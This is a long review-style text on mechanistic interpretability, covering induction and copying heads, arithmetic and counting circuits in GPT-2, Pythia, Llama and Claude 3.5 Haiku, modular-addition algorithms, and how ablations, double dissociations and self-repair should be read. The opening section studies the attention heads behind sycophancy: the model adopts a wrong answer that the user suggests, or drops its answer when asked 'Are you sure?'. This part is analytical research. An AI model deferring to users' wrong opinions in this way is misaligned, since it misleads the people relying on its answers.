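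Induction is an obvious possible explanation. The prompt ended with the start of a reply, "I believe the answer is (", which repeats the user's sentence up to the answer letter. An ordinary induction head would attend to the "B" after the earlier bracket and copy it, so the supposed opinion heads might have nothing to do with opinions.

Chen and colleagues therefore scored all 1,024 heads for prefix matching and copying on repeated random tokens. They classed a head as an induction head if it was in the top 5% on both scores. Seven heads met both criteria, but none was among the ten strongest opinion heads, which all had copying scores close to zero.

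This rules out the simplest version of the suspicion, that the opinion heads are the model's typical induction heads. It doesn't rule out every form of copying, for two reasons. First, the threshold is strict, and Arditi's results for the base version of the same model suggest that more than seven heads contribute to induction. Second, the copying score counts only a head's direct effect on the logits. Chen and colleagues say that opinion heads write their signal in a form that later layers must turn into an answer, so these heads would score low on direct copying even if they did copy something.

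A better test reworded the opinion itself. Instead of naming hydrogen, the user might describe it as the lightest and most abundant element, in words that did not occur in the answer. A head that only copies tokens would then have had no letter or matching word to copy. Eight of the ten strongest heads were the same as before, and the effects of individual early heads in the two settings were strongly correlated (r = 0.86).

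The description could still match the answer in meaning, and here scores on random tokens are less help. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) notes that random tokens make the test independent of what the model's token vectors encode. This is useful for comparing models with different token vectors, but it also means that the test says little about matching by meaning. The consequences depend on the kind of head:

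- The invented cat–kitten head would pass the prefix-matching test. Halfway through the second copy of 50 random tokens, with about 75 unrelated positions competing, it would still give two thirds of its attention to the correct one. A high score therefore doesn't show that a head requires exact matches.
- A head that matches the meanings of whole words or phrases could fail, because random tokens form none. Feucht and colleagues' concept heads may be an example.

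So the low scores alone don't rule out that opinion heads copy by meaning, but another experiment makes this less likely. Chen and colleagues took a head's output from one trivia question, where the user had suggested a wrong answer, and inserted it into an unrelated question. Outputs from the later-layer heads that retrieve answers made the first question's wrong answer much more likely, while outputs from opinion heads had only about a fifth of that effect.

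A head that copied the meaning of the answer should have carried it into the new question, as Feucht and colleagues' concept heads carried "child" from one translation prompt to another. Chen and colleagues infer that opinion heads mostly write a reference to the user's choice, and that later heads use this reference to find the answer in the same prompt. Some matching by meaning may still help identify which answer the user means, but the opinion heads don't seem to output a copy of that answer. Scoring the ten heads on Feucht and colleagues' concept-copying test would check this more directly.

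The same question can apply to other general mechanisms, such as copy suppression. In Chen and colleagues' study, a largely different set of heads became important when the user only asked "Are you sure?", and several of them seemed to suppress the model's original answer. That answer was already in the conversation, so this looks like copy suppression. But head 10.7 in GPT-2 small suppresses copying in response to a prediction that earlier layers have made. The heads in the study act before layer 17, and in the main experiments no answer was visible in the model's predictions until that layer. If these heads do suppress copying, they probably detect what to suppress in some other way.

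## Do arithmetic and counting circuits turn out to be parts of broader mechanisms?

In arithmetic, unlike copying, the answer usually isn't in the prompt. A model could produce it with one general procedure, many memorised sums, or something in between. The best-studied arithmetic circuits in language models are general in some respects and narrow in others.

### Greater-than in GPT-2

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 small sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". A sensible continuation is a two-digit number above 32. If YY stands for the last two digits of the start year and p_y for the probability of continuing with y, their measure of success is

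Σ_{y > YY} p_y − Σ_{y ≤ YY} p_y

GPT-2 averaged 81.7%. In its circuit for this task, a few attention heads carry the start year to the end of the sentence, and the MLP blocks in layers 8 to 11 raise the logits of larger numbers. No single neuron can do this, because a neuron only scales a fixed pattern of logits up or down, and the right pattern depends on the start year. The summed contributions of the ten most important neurons in one block roughly produce the right pattern.

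Hanna and colleagues tried other prompts to test whether the circuit was specific to the end dates of events. The table uses 32 as the example number.

| Prompt | What GPT-2 favours | Role of the original circuit |
|---|---|---|
| The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17 | Larger numbers | Recovers 98.8% of performance alone |
| The price of that [item] ranges from $1732 to $17 | Larger numbers | Recovers 88.9% |
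| 1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 1732, 17 | Larger numbers | Recovers 67.8% |
| 1732 is smaller than 17 | 32 again | Not used |
| The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17 | Larger numbers (wrong) | Used |
| The war lasted from the year 732 BC to the year 7 | Larger numbers (wrong) | Used |

The prices show that the circuit isn't limited to dates. The two errors are more informative, because a mechanism for plausible dates would have favoured smaller numbers there. A mechanism that promotes numbers larger than the one given would produce both the successes and these mistakes. But this description is too broad, because the circuit doesn't operate in every case where it would help. GPT-2 relies on other components for "1732 is smaller than 17".

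Hanna and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-2's MLP blocks compare numbers or look up a memorised list of larger ones. The distinction matters for deciding whether GPT-2 understands order, but less for deciding whether the circuit is part of a broader mechanism, because a lookup table used for prompts about both wars and prices is still one mechanism with several narrow uses.

### Heads that count

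Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, found attention heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "2" into "3". They found them with the same kind of weight calculation that revealed what head 10.7 writes. A head passes the test for "Monday" if, among the days of the week, it gives "Tuesday" the highest logit. Gould and colleagues call it a successor head if it passes for more than half of the tokens in eight sequences, which include numerals, number words, months and letters. They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

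A head could pass by storing a separate table for each sequence. To test for something more general, Gould and colleagues examined the strongest successor head in Pythia-1.4B and the representations it reads. They proposed that the representation of the i-th item in sequence s is roughly a sum,

v_i + v_s

where v_i encodes the position and v_s the sequence. They learned how to separate the two parts, then took the position part from Roman numerals, which they had not used for this. Combining the position of "III" with the sequence of "January" gave "March". This worked for every numeral up to XII except I, V and X, which are also letters of the alphabet.

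The position part seems to contain features for the last digit. A probe trained on numerals to predict the position modulo 10 (its last digit) was right for 94 of 102 tokens from the other sequences. Replacing the feature for 5 with the feature for 7 in "fifth" made the head promote "eighth". When the new digit was larger, such edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months. They did not work for days or letters, so the shared mechanism may not cover every sequence the head can continue.

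The head does more than count. In ordinary text, succession accounted for 38.2% of its total reduction in loss. It also helped predict acronyms, such as "MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager (". Incrementing numbers and incrementing months look like two cases of one function, but no obvious description covers acronyms as well. The head is therefore both a general mechanism for counting and polysemantic.

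### Addition in text without a written sum

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied addition in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They approximated its MLP layers with a network of more interpretable features and traced how the features affect one another. For 36 + 59, one set of features estimates the rough size of the answer while another computes its last digit. The second set includes a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other ends in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5.

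Lindsey and colleagues then looked at other text on which this feature was active. In an astronomical table, a measurement began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was likely to be 45. Another example was a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the publication year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, which is consistent with 9 + 9 ending in 8.

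The intervention shows that the feature affects the citation, which we couldn't conclude from the feature's activity alone. But these selected examples don't show how often the model adds in some other way. Lindsey and colleagues also say their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides a more systematic test, asking Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model seems to add 6 and 8 to get 14, and then convert 14 to February. It represents months in a circle, but it doesn't seem to find the answer by moving six steps around that circle.

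For ordinary sums, months, weekdays and hours, they searched separately for the part of the activations that determines the answer. They then moved values between tasks at layer 18:

- **From sums to months.** Inserting the values from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". This worked about as reliably as the model's own answers to such questions.
- **From months to sums.** Inserting the values from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum made the model output 14, or sometimes 114, in over 60% of cases. It never output a month.

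Sums of 9 and 21 also produced different numbers, although both correspond to September. Addition around a 12-month circle would have produced the same number for both. Feucht and colleagues searched each task separately, so the search did not require the values to transfer.

They also identified 28 neurons in layer 18 that write to the part of the activations used for ordinary sums. These included all the neurons they had found for months and weekdays, and all but one of those for hours. Setting the 28 to zero cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. When they kept the 28 and removed the layer's other MLP neurons, accuracy was 86%.

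This is strong evidence of absorption, but only for the addition step. Some other mechanism must turn 14 into "February", which Feucht and colleagues did not study. That conversion seems to cause many of the model's mistakes. On month questions that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the transplanted values still gave the correct sum in 63% of cases.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that such a circuit is a reason to trust the model on new additions, as long as the circuit still controls the output. That condition may often not hold. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only forward steps, not questions such as "four months before July". *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes an earlier arithmetic circuit that worked on simple text prompts but failed on word problems and code.

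### Is arithmetic only a collection of narrow rules?

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They studied prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in four models, including Llama3-8B, and examined the neurons that mattered most. One was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raised the logits of numbers in that range. Others responded when an operand was even or fell in a certain range. Each neuron raises the right answer's logit only slightly, but they argue that the model succeeds because many such rules, which they call a "bag of heuristics", raise the logit of the same number.

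A neuron matched a proposed rule if the prompts that most activated it overlapped by more than 60% with the prompts the rule would cover. Of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation, 91% matched at least one rule. Removing the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the prompts that rule covered by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and usually lowered accuracy less on other prompts. About 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to that operation.

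If these rules are unrelated, they are not parts of a general mechanism. A researcher who found the neuron for results between 150 and 180 would then have a complete account of that rule, and testing more sums would only reveal more rules.

However, parts of a general mechanism can look like separate rules when researchers examine them one at a time. The 28 neurons in Feucht and colleagues' study fall into groups whose activations repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers. A neuron in the period-2 group looks like a rule about even or odd results. But within each group, the neurons' outputs add up to a vector whose angle gives the remainder when the sum is divided by the group's period. For 18 + 4, the vectors for periods 10 and 20 both point to 2.

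As with the floppy ears, we can test the description by checking whether it predicts new cases. Feucht and colleagues fitted directions for these periods on ordinary sums, then used them to change the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours. This favours a general mechanism for addition, although they had to make their intervention ten times stronger than the original signal.

The two studies conflict less directly than their conclusions suggest. Nikankin and colleagues covered four operations and 16 layers, whereas Feucht and colleagues explained addition in one layer of a slightly later model. Multiplication may still depend on a bag of heuristics. The two groups also mean different things by "general". Nikankin and colleagues ask whether one procedure covers all numbers, and their prompts contained only digits and symbols, so they could not tell whether the rules also serve questions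 about months. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the feature for 6 and 9 handles a narrow set of digits but is used in a very wide range of texts. A collection of memorised rules can therefore be the general mechanism behind many narrow behaviours.

### Clocks, pizzas and remainders

Different researchers gave incompatible accounts of how small networks do modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by n. They disagreed even though networks trained on a single operation should be easier to explain, since researchers know exactly what the task is and can test every input.

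In both main accounts, the network first places the inputs a and b on a circle, at angles θ_a = 2πfa/n and θ_b = 2πfb/n. The frequency f sets how many times the numbers 0 to n − 1 go round the circle. The network uses several frequencies at once.

In the Clock account, the network combines the two points to obtain the angle θ_a + θ_b. It then scores each possible answer c by

Σ_f cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n)

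Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. A wrong answer may give a high value at one frequency but gives lower values at others.

In the Pizza account, the network simply adds the two points as vectors. The horizontal coordinate of the result is

cos θ_a + cos θ_b = 2 cos((θ_a − θ_b)/2) cos((θ_a + θ_b)/2)

The second factor depends on a + b, as it should, but the first depends on how far apart a and b are. If a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle, their vectors cancel and that frequency gives no information.

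McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, recount the evidence for the Clock and Pizza accounts. Supporters of the Clock found circles and a few frequencies in the weights, and used ablations to confirm that the network needed them. But the Pizza account requires the same circles and frequencies, so the ablations can't distinguish the two accounts. Supporters of the Pizza changed the attention mechanism and found networks whose outputs depended on the distance between the inputs a and b, which suggested that small changes in design could produce different algorithms for the same task.

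McCracken and colleagues propose that both are versions of one algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. For n = 12, the theorem lets us identify a number from 0 to 11 by its remainders after division by 3 and by 4. If both remainders are 2, the number must be 2. A prime n has no smaller factors to use, but a network can do something similar with sets of numbers that lie close together on a circle.

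If n = 7 and the correct answer is 0, a neuron with frequency 1 that peaks at 0 is positive for 6, 0 and 1. With frequency 2, the order around the circle becomes 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, so a neuron that peaks at 0 is positive for 3, 0 and 4. Only 0 is in both sets. McCracken and colleagues call such sets approximate cosets and prove that a number of frequencies proportional to log n is enough to single out the answer with high probability.

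A vague enough description could fit any two algorithms, so this one should be judged by its predictions. As it predicts, the number of frequencies in trained networks grew roughly with log n. For n = 66, which is not prime, networks tended to use frequencies that give exact cosets. When McCracken and colleagues replaced neurons with fitted sine waves, the networks remained accurate, although transformers needed more complicated waves after the first layer.

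In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues went further and argued that the Clock, as originally described, does not arise in practice. They downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network from the original research and examined the inputs to the first layer of neurons. A Clock should produce a ring, because the point for a + b always lies on the circle. Both networks instead produced a filled disc, as vector addition does.

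*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) complicates this conclusion. It measured how little the correct answer's logit depends on the distance between a and b. The original research reported 0.85 for a Clock and 0.17 for a Pizza, and the new networks all scored at least 0.976. The results may be compatible, since the earlier conclusion concerns the first layer and the new measurement concerns the output. Later computation could remove the dependence on distance that vector addition introduces. In that case, "Clock" would be a better description of the whole network's behaviour than of its first layer.

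### Combining permutations

The same kind of dispute arose over networks that learn other group operations. A group is a set whose elements can be combined and undone. The usual example is S₅, the 120 ways of rearranging five items, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. The network receives two elements, x and y, and must output their combination, xy.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposed that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix ρ(x), multiplies the matrices for x and y, and converts the result back into a rearrangement. The trigonometric account of modular addition is a special case of this method. In 2024, Dashiell Stander and colleagues instead proposed that neurons work with cosets. For example, one neuron might be inactive if xy moves item 1 to place 3, and otherwise lower the score of every answer that makes this move. Together,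 many such neurons would lower the score of every answer except the correct one.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that all the networks they examined had the properties each account describes. Each neuron's weights were combinations of entries from one type of matrix and were also nearly constant on cosets. But neither account explained how the neurons work together. The matrix account left out how the neurons multiply matrices, and the coset account allowed many choices of weights, some of which would give wrong answers.

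The missing piece was a small set of vectors, B, that the matrices only rearrange. For S₅ there can be five of them, evenly spaced in four dimensions, so that rearranging the items just swaps the vectors around. The network's score for an answer z is then a sum of terms like

−Σ_{b, b′ in B} bᵀ ρ(x⁻¹ z y⁻¹) b′ · ReLU(aᵀ(b − b′))

Here a is a fixed vector, unrelated to the a in modular addition, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If z is correct, x⁻¹ z y⁻¹ is the rearrangement that changes nothing. The product bᵀb′ is then largest when b and b′ are the same vector, but the ReLU gives those pairs a weight of zero, so they don't lower the score. A wrong z moves some vectors onto others, so some pairs with nonzero weight have large products, which lowers the score.

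This account also explains why networks learn one type of matrix for S₅ much more often than another of the same size, which the matrix account left open. The smallest set for the more common type has five vectors, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons, one for each pair. The other type needs at least ten vectors, and therefore at least 100 neurons.

Stander and colleagues supported the coset account with causal interventions. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network for which the account could not be true, and the results went in the same direction. The interventions' success was therefore only weak evidence for the account, although their failure could have counted against it.

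Wu and colleagues therefore tried a stricter test, in which an explanation must yield a proof that the network gets at least a certain share of inputs right, in less time than it takes to check them all. They trained 100 networks on S₅. The coset account guaranteed no accuracy above 0% for any of them. Their own combined account guaranteed at least 95% for 45 networks, in about a third of the time, but guaranteed nothing for roughly half. These poor guarantees led them to many networks that the combined account did not fit, because some of the required pairs of vectors were missing or a was not the same for every pair. A poor guarantee doesn't refute an explanation by itself, since the proof may be too cautious.

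## What does an ablation show when mechanisms nest?

Most of the causal evidence so far comes from ablations. An ablation can show that a behaviour depends on a component, but several arrangements create the same dependence. Suppose a researcher finds a component by studying a narrow behaviour and then removes it. If nothing else in the network makes up for the loss, the four situations that look alike predict these results:

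| What the component is | Narrow behaviour | Similar inputs outside the narrow description | Unrelated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general mechanism | Gets worse | Get worse | Little change |
| A polysemantic component | Gets worse | Little change | Some get worse |
| One of two parallel mechanisms | Little change | Get worse if only this component handles them | Little change |
| Shared infrastructure | Gets worse | Get worse | Get worse |

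The narrow behaviour gets worse in three of the four rows, so testing it alone reveals little about which case applies. Testing similar inputs helps to distinguish a general mechanism from a polysemantic component, and testing unrelated tasks helps to distinguish a general mechanism from infrastructure. To detect parallel mechanisms, the researcher has to remove both at once.

To use the last column, a researcher must also know which tasks are unrelated. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the feature that helps to add 36 and 59 also affects the year in a journal citation. A researcher who thought citations were unrelated to addition could have mistaken that feature for a polysemantic one.

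### Removing the cat–kitten head

On a text that repeats "cat", the invented similarity head and the exact-match head both favour the right continuation by a margin of 0.987. Removing either head reduces this margin to 0, so the two ablations give identical results. They differ only on a text with "kitten" in place of the earlier "cat", where removing the similarity head lowers the margin by 0.964 and removing the exact-match head leaves it unchanged.

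With one head per network, we could have learned this by running the intact networks on "kitten". In a real model, another head might be responsible for the model's success on "kitten", and the ablation tests whether this one is. The model might also contain both heads. If their outputs simply add up, the results are:

| Network | Head removed | Preference with earlier "cat" | Preference with earlier "kitten" |
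|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity head only | Similarity | 0.987 → 0 | 0.964 → 0 |
| Exact-match head only | Exact-match | 0.987 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Both | Similarity | 1.974 → 0.987 | 0.964 → 0 |
| Both | Exact-match | 1.974 → 0.987 | 0.964 → 0.964 |

A researcher who counts right answers instead of measuring the preference will miss the similarity head's effect on "cat". In the network with both heads, that head supplies half the preference on "cat", but the model still picks the right word when either head is removed. Removing the similarity head therefore seems to affect only "kitten".

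### Double dissociations

When damage impairs one task and spares another, the impaired task may simply be harder. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which one lesion impairs task 1 but not task 2, and another does the reverse. Difficulty alone can't explain this pattern, because neither task is consistently easier to disrupt. Feucht and colleagues found it for nonsense copying and translation when they separately removed two sets of copying heads from Llama-2-7B.

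A double dissociation shows that two tasks depend on different parts of a network, but those parts can belong to one mechanism. In the cat–kitten head, for example, suppose the vector for "cat" has a part shared with "kitten", which accounts for 0.8 of its similarity with itself, and a distinctive part, which accounts for the other 0.2. Task 1 is to prefer an exact match to a near one, as in "the kitten purred, the cat hissed, the cat". Task 2 is to find a near match when there is no exact one, as in "the kitten purred, the train stopped, the cat".

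| Lesion | Task 1: preference for "hissed" | Task 2: preference for "purred" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Shared part removed | 0.46 | 0 |
| Distinctive part removed | 0 | 0.96 |

Removing the shared part lowers the scores for "cat" and "kitten" from 5 and 4 to 1 and 0. Task 1 is unaffected, because softmax depends only on the difference between scores, which is still 1. Without the distinctive part, both words score 4 and get equal attention. This is a perfect double dissociation, even though a single head applies a single rule and both parts contribute to the same similarity score. A similarity mechanism spread over many heads could divide in the same way, and removing whole heads would make it look like two mechanisms.

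Dissociations are also rarely perfect in practice. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) changed either the direction or the length of a model's activation vectors, then repaired one part of the computation at a time. Repairing attention recovered 28.4% of the damage from changed directions and 15.2% of the damage from changed lengths. Repairing the normalisation step, which rescales each vector, recovered 13.7% of the direction damage and 29.9% of the length damage. The paper calls this a double dissociation but describes the pathways as only "partially distinct", which is fair because each repair reduced both kinds of damage.

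Damage to different tasks can also be hard to compare because it is measured in different units. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed heads and layers one at a time to see whether this harmed comprehension or production more, controlling for how much each removal disturbed the model's predictions overall. It then withdrew its index for individual components because the result depended on how the two scores were scaled. A crossed pattern avoids this problem if each comparison stays within one task. We can say that lesion A harms translation more than lesion B does, and that B harms copying more than A does, without deciding how many points of translation equal one point of copying.

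Different impairments do not require separate sets of components. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) looked for sets of attention heads whose removal made a classifier assign a model's output to a chosen language disorder. The sets for different disorders had many heads in common.

### Are circuits specific to their tasks?

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, by Michael Li and Nishant Subramani, applies the last column of the first table to six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, a multiple-choice task about object colours, and easy and hard school science questions. They studied five Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

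For each task's circuit, Li and Subramani kept the units that ranked in the top 10% for at least half of 1,000 inputs. They did this first with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the units, then with single MLP neurons. They also compared edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) and relevance patching (RelP), two methods that estimate a unit's importance from information passed backwards through the network.

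They then set each circuit's outputs to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new inputs per task. If Δ_A^B is the drop in accuracy on task A after removing task B's circuit, the specificity gap for task A is

Δ_A^A − (1/5) Σ_{B≠A} Δ_A^B

where the sum covers the other five tasks. If removing the addition circuit costs 70 points on addition, and removing the other circuits costs 65 on average, the gap is 5 points. The table gives the average gaps, along with the share of each input's top units that the task's circuit covers.

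| Units | Method | Specificity gap | Median share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 88.6% |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 5.4 points | 78.4% |
| Single neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 points | 3.9% |
| Single neurons | RelP | 26.8 points | 4.5% |

When the units were heads and blocks, removing another task's circuit harmed performance on a task almost as much as removing that task's own circuit. The neuron circuits were much more specific, but they covered only a small part of what the model used on any one input. So whether a circuit counts as specific to its task can depend on which units the researcher chooses.

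The results also depend on the method. On average, the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56% of their combined components, while the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task shared only 23%. The RelP gap averaged 5.4 points, but it was about 13 points in the two Gemma models and close to zero in the other three.

Two tasks, addition and indirect objects, did not follow the pattern. Li and Subramani compared the addition circuit with each of the others and removed only the components that the other circuit lacked. Accuracy fell by 95% on addition and by 25% on other tasks. For indirect objects, removing the neuron circuit had no effect on accuracy. A follow-up on Gemma 2 2B, which used sparse autoencoder features as the units, suggests why. Removing the 256 features that recurred across at least half of the sentences left accuracy at 100%, but removing each sentence's own top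 features made the correct name at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from sentence to sentence. Keeping only the recurring units can therefore discard those that produce the answer.

### Shared components and shared algorithms

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head is an attention sink, with 76% of its attention on the first token. Another attends to the answer labels in the multiple-choice tasks. The third, head 15.18, puts 34% of its attention on the digits in addition problems, 47% on the true and false values in Boolean logic, and 47% on the names in the indirect-object sentences.

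Earlier researchers sometimes took shared components as evidence of a shared algorithm, as when they found that 78% of the heads in GPT-2 medium's indirect object circuit were also used in a task about coloured objects. Li and Subramani warn against this inference, since a component may be shared only because every task needs it. For example, MLP blocks might convert tokens into a usable form or store facts. Two tasks could also use different features of the same block.

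They also suggest that low specificity may reflect how models work rather than a failure of circuit discovery. Training may produce reusable operations, such as finding a relevant item in the text, that support many behaviours and help models to generalise.

A small specificity gap fits both readings. The size of the ablations is also a problem. In Gemma 2 2B, the top 10% of components for an input included 20 to 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks on average. Removing most of a model's MLP blocks would probably ruin its performance on every task, whether or not the tasks share an algorithm.

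Head 15.18 is the best candidate for a reusable operation because it attends to whichever tokens carry the problem. But its attention pattern doesn't show what it writes. Transplanting its output into another prompt would test this. The same test could be used on the 14 MLP blocks, whose roles Li and Subramani did not examine.

### When the rest of the network responds

The predictions in the first table assume that the other components work as before. In practice, they often change in ways that reduce the damage. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla model. They gave it 1,209 prompts about facts, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts.

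A layer's direct effect is how much its own output adds to the answer's logit. Its total effect is how much the logit changes when that output is replaced and later layers respond to the change. In the experiment, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most layers and prompts, although one would expect it to be larger because later layers also lose an input they may depend on. A later attention layer contributed more than before, and late MLP layers that had been lowering the answer's logit lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, these responses together offset about 70% of the reduction in the logit.

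Wang and colleagues guessed that models learn backups because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect when they removed single heads from GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models reading ordinary text. They defined

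self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but it varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded what the head had contributed.

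Part of it requires no other head or neuron to do anything new. Before computing logits, a model divides the residual stream by a factor S that depends on its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller factor S′ and everything that remains counts for more:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

Suppose the logit was 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but treat the figure as a rough guide.

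### Backups and counterweights

Self-repair by other components can come from a backup, which does the removed component's work, or from a counterweight, which had been opposing that component and now opposes it less. Only a backup is a parallel mechanism. Imagine a component that adds 1 to the right answer's logit. In one network, removing it causes a backup to add 0.7. In another, a counterweight normally subtracts 0.7 in response to the component, and stops when the component is gone. The logit falls by 0.3 in both networks, but removing the later component gives different results:

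| Later component | Change when removed alone | Change when removed after the main component |
|---|---|---|
| Backup | 0 | −0.7 |
| Counterweight | +0.7 | 0 |

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much apparent self-repair comes from counterweights. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried just over half of the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, they moved their activations in steps from the value for the given statement (λ = 1) to the value for its opposite (λ = −1). They then measured how much each of 81 later directions, such as single neurons, contributed to the verdict:

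E(λ) = own + γλ

A backup that switches on when the signal disappears should stay flat and then rise, while a counterweight should change steadily and have a negative γ. Of the 81 directions, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The copy-suppressing heads that account for 39% of self-repair in GPT-2 small's name task are similar because they oppose a prediction less when it weakens.

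Comparable evidence comes from intact models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, many layers partly reverse what the previous layer wrote. When they scaled down the earlier output, the reversal weakened roughly in proportion. When they removed that output, some layers, especially early ones, wrote in its direction instead. But they didn't see this pattern in GPT-2, so it can't explain self-repair in the circuit for indirect objects.

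*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence of backups in that circuit. Removing the three name movers reduced the logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28. Removing them together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate ablations added together. The paper also proves that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every test that removes one component from the intact model.

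They therefore measure each head's effect before and after removing the name movers, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. A score of 1 means that every known backup ranks above every other head, and 0.5 is chance. This method scored 0.941, and ordinary single ablation scored 0.603. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave a score of about 0.40, so the backups' importance depended on which heads were missing.

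Ahmad and colleagues describe these heads differently. Of the ten heads in the circuit that their intervention could reach, seven followed the straight-line law, all with negative slopes. From this, Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the reported backup was already active in the intact model. But a negative slope alone doesn't settle this, because a head whose contribution is always positive also has a negative slope if it steadily contributes more as the name movers weaken. Such a head is still a second route to the answer.

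Both processes can occur in one model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M, one at a time. These heads copy information from earlier text. As more of them were removed, the backup response grew and copy suppression almost disappeared.

A small drop after an ablation doesn't show that the model wasn't using the component, because other components may compensate for its loss. This self-repair can also make a general mechanism look narrower than it is. If other heads compensate for the loss of the similarity head on "cat" but not on "kitten", removing the similarity head will seem to affect only near matches. Such uneven repair could produce one half of a double dissociation, so researchers should repeat the ablation with the likely backups also removed.

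### What replaces the missing output

An ablation replaces a component's output, and the choice of replacement can reverse the conclusion. The table shows the preference for "purred" that remains after ablating each of two invented heads on "the cat purred, the train stopped, the cat". Before ablation, the preference is 0.987 for both heads.

| Replacement for the head's output | Similarity head | Exact-match head |
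|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Average over texts in which "purred" always follows "cat" | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| Output on a text with "purred" and "stopped" exchanged | −0.987 | −0.987 |
| Output on a text with "kitten" in place of the earlier "cat" | 0.964 | 0 |

The average in the second row preserves the answer, so that ablation seems to show that neither head matters. Swapping the two continuations does twice as much damage as zero ablation because it inserts evidence for the wrong word. Only the replacement from the "kitten" text distinguishes the heads, even though the researcher is still testing an exact match.

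Ahmad and colleagues put this in general terms. Let m be the midpoint between a component's activations on two contrasting inputs, and Δ the second activation minus the first. Replacing the activation with v then amounts to a dose of

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Zero ablation is neutral only if m is zero. Mean ablation is roughly neutral on average but can be far from neutral for individual pairs, especially those with a small Δ. Resampling replaces the component's output with its output on another input, so the dose depends on which input the researcher draws.

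Zero ablation also tends to disturb normalisation more than other kinds of ablation do. Rushing and Nanda examined a head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, where only the rescaling step could change in response to the head's removal. Replacing the head's output with zero sometimes raised the right answer's logit, even though the head had been contributing positively to it. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation factor fixed.

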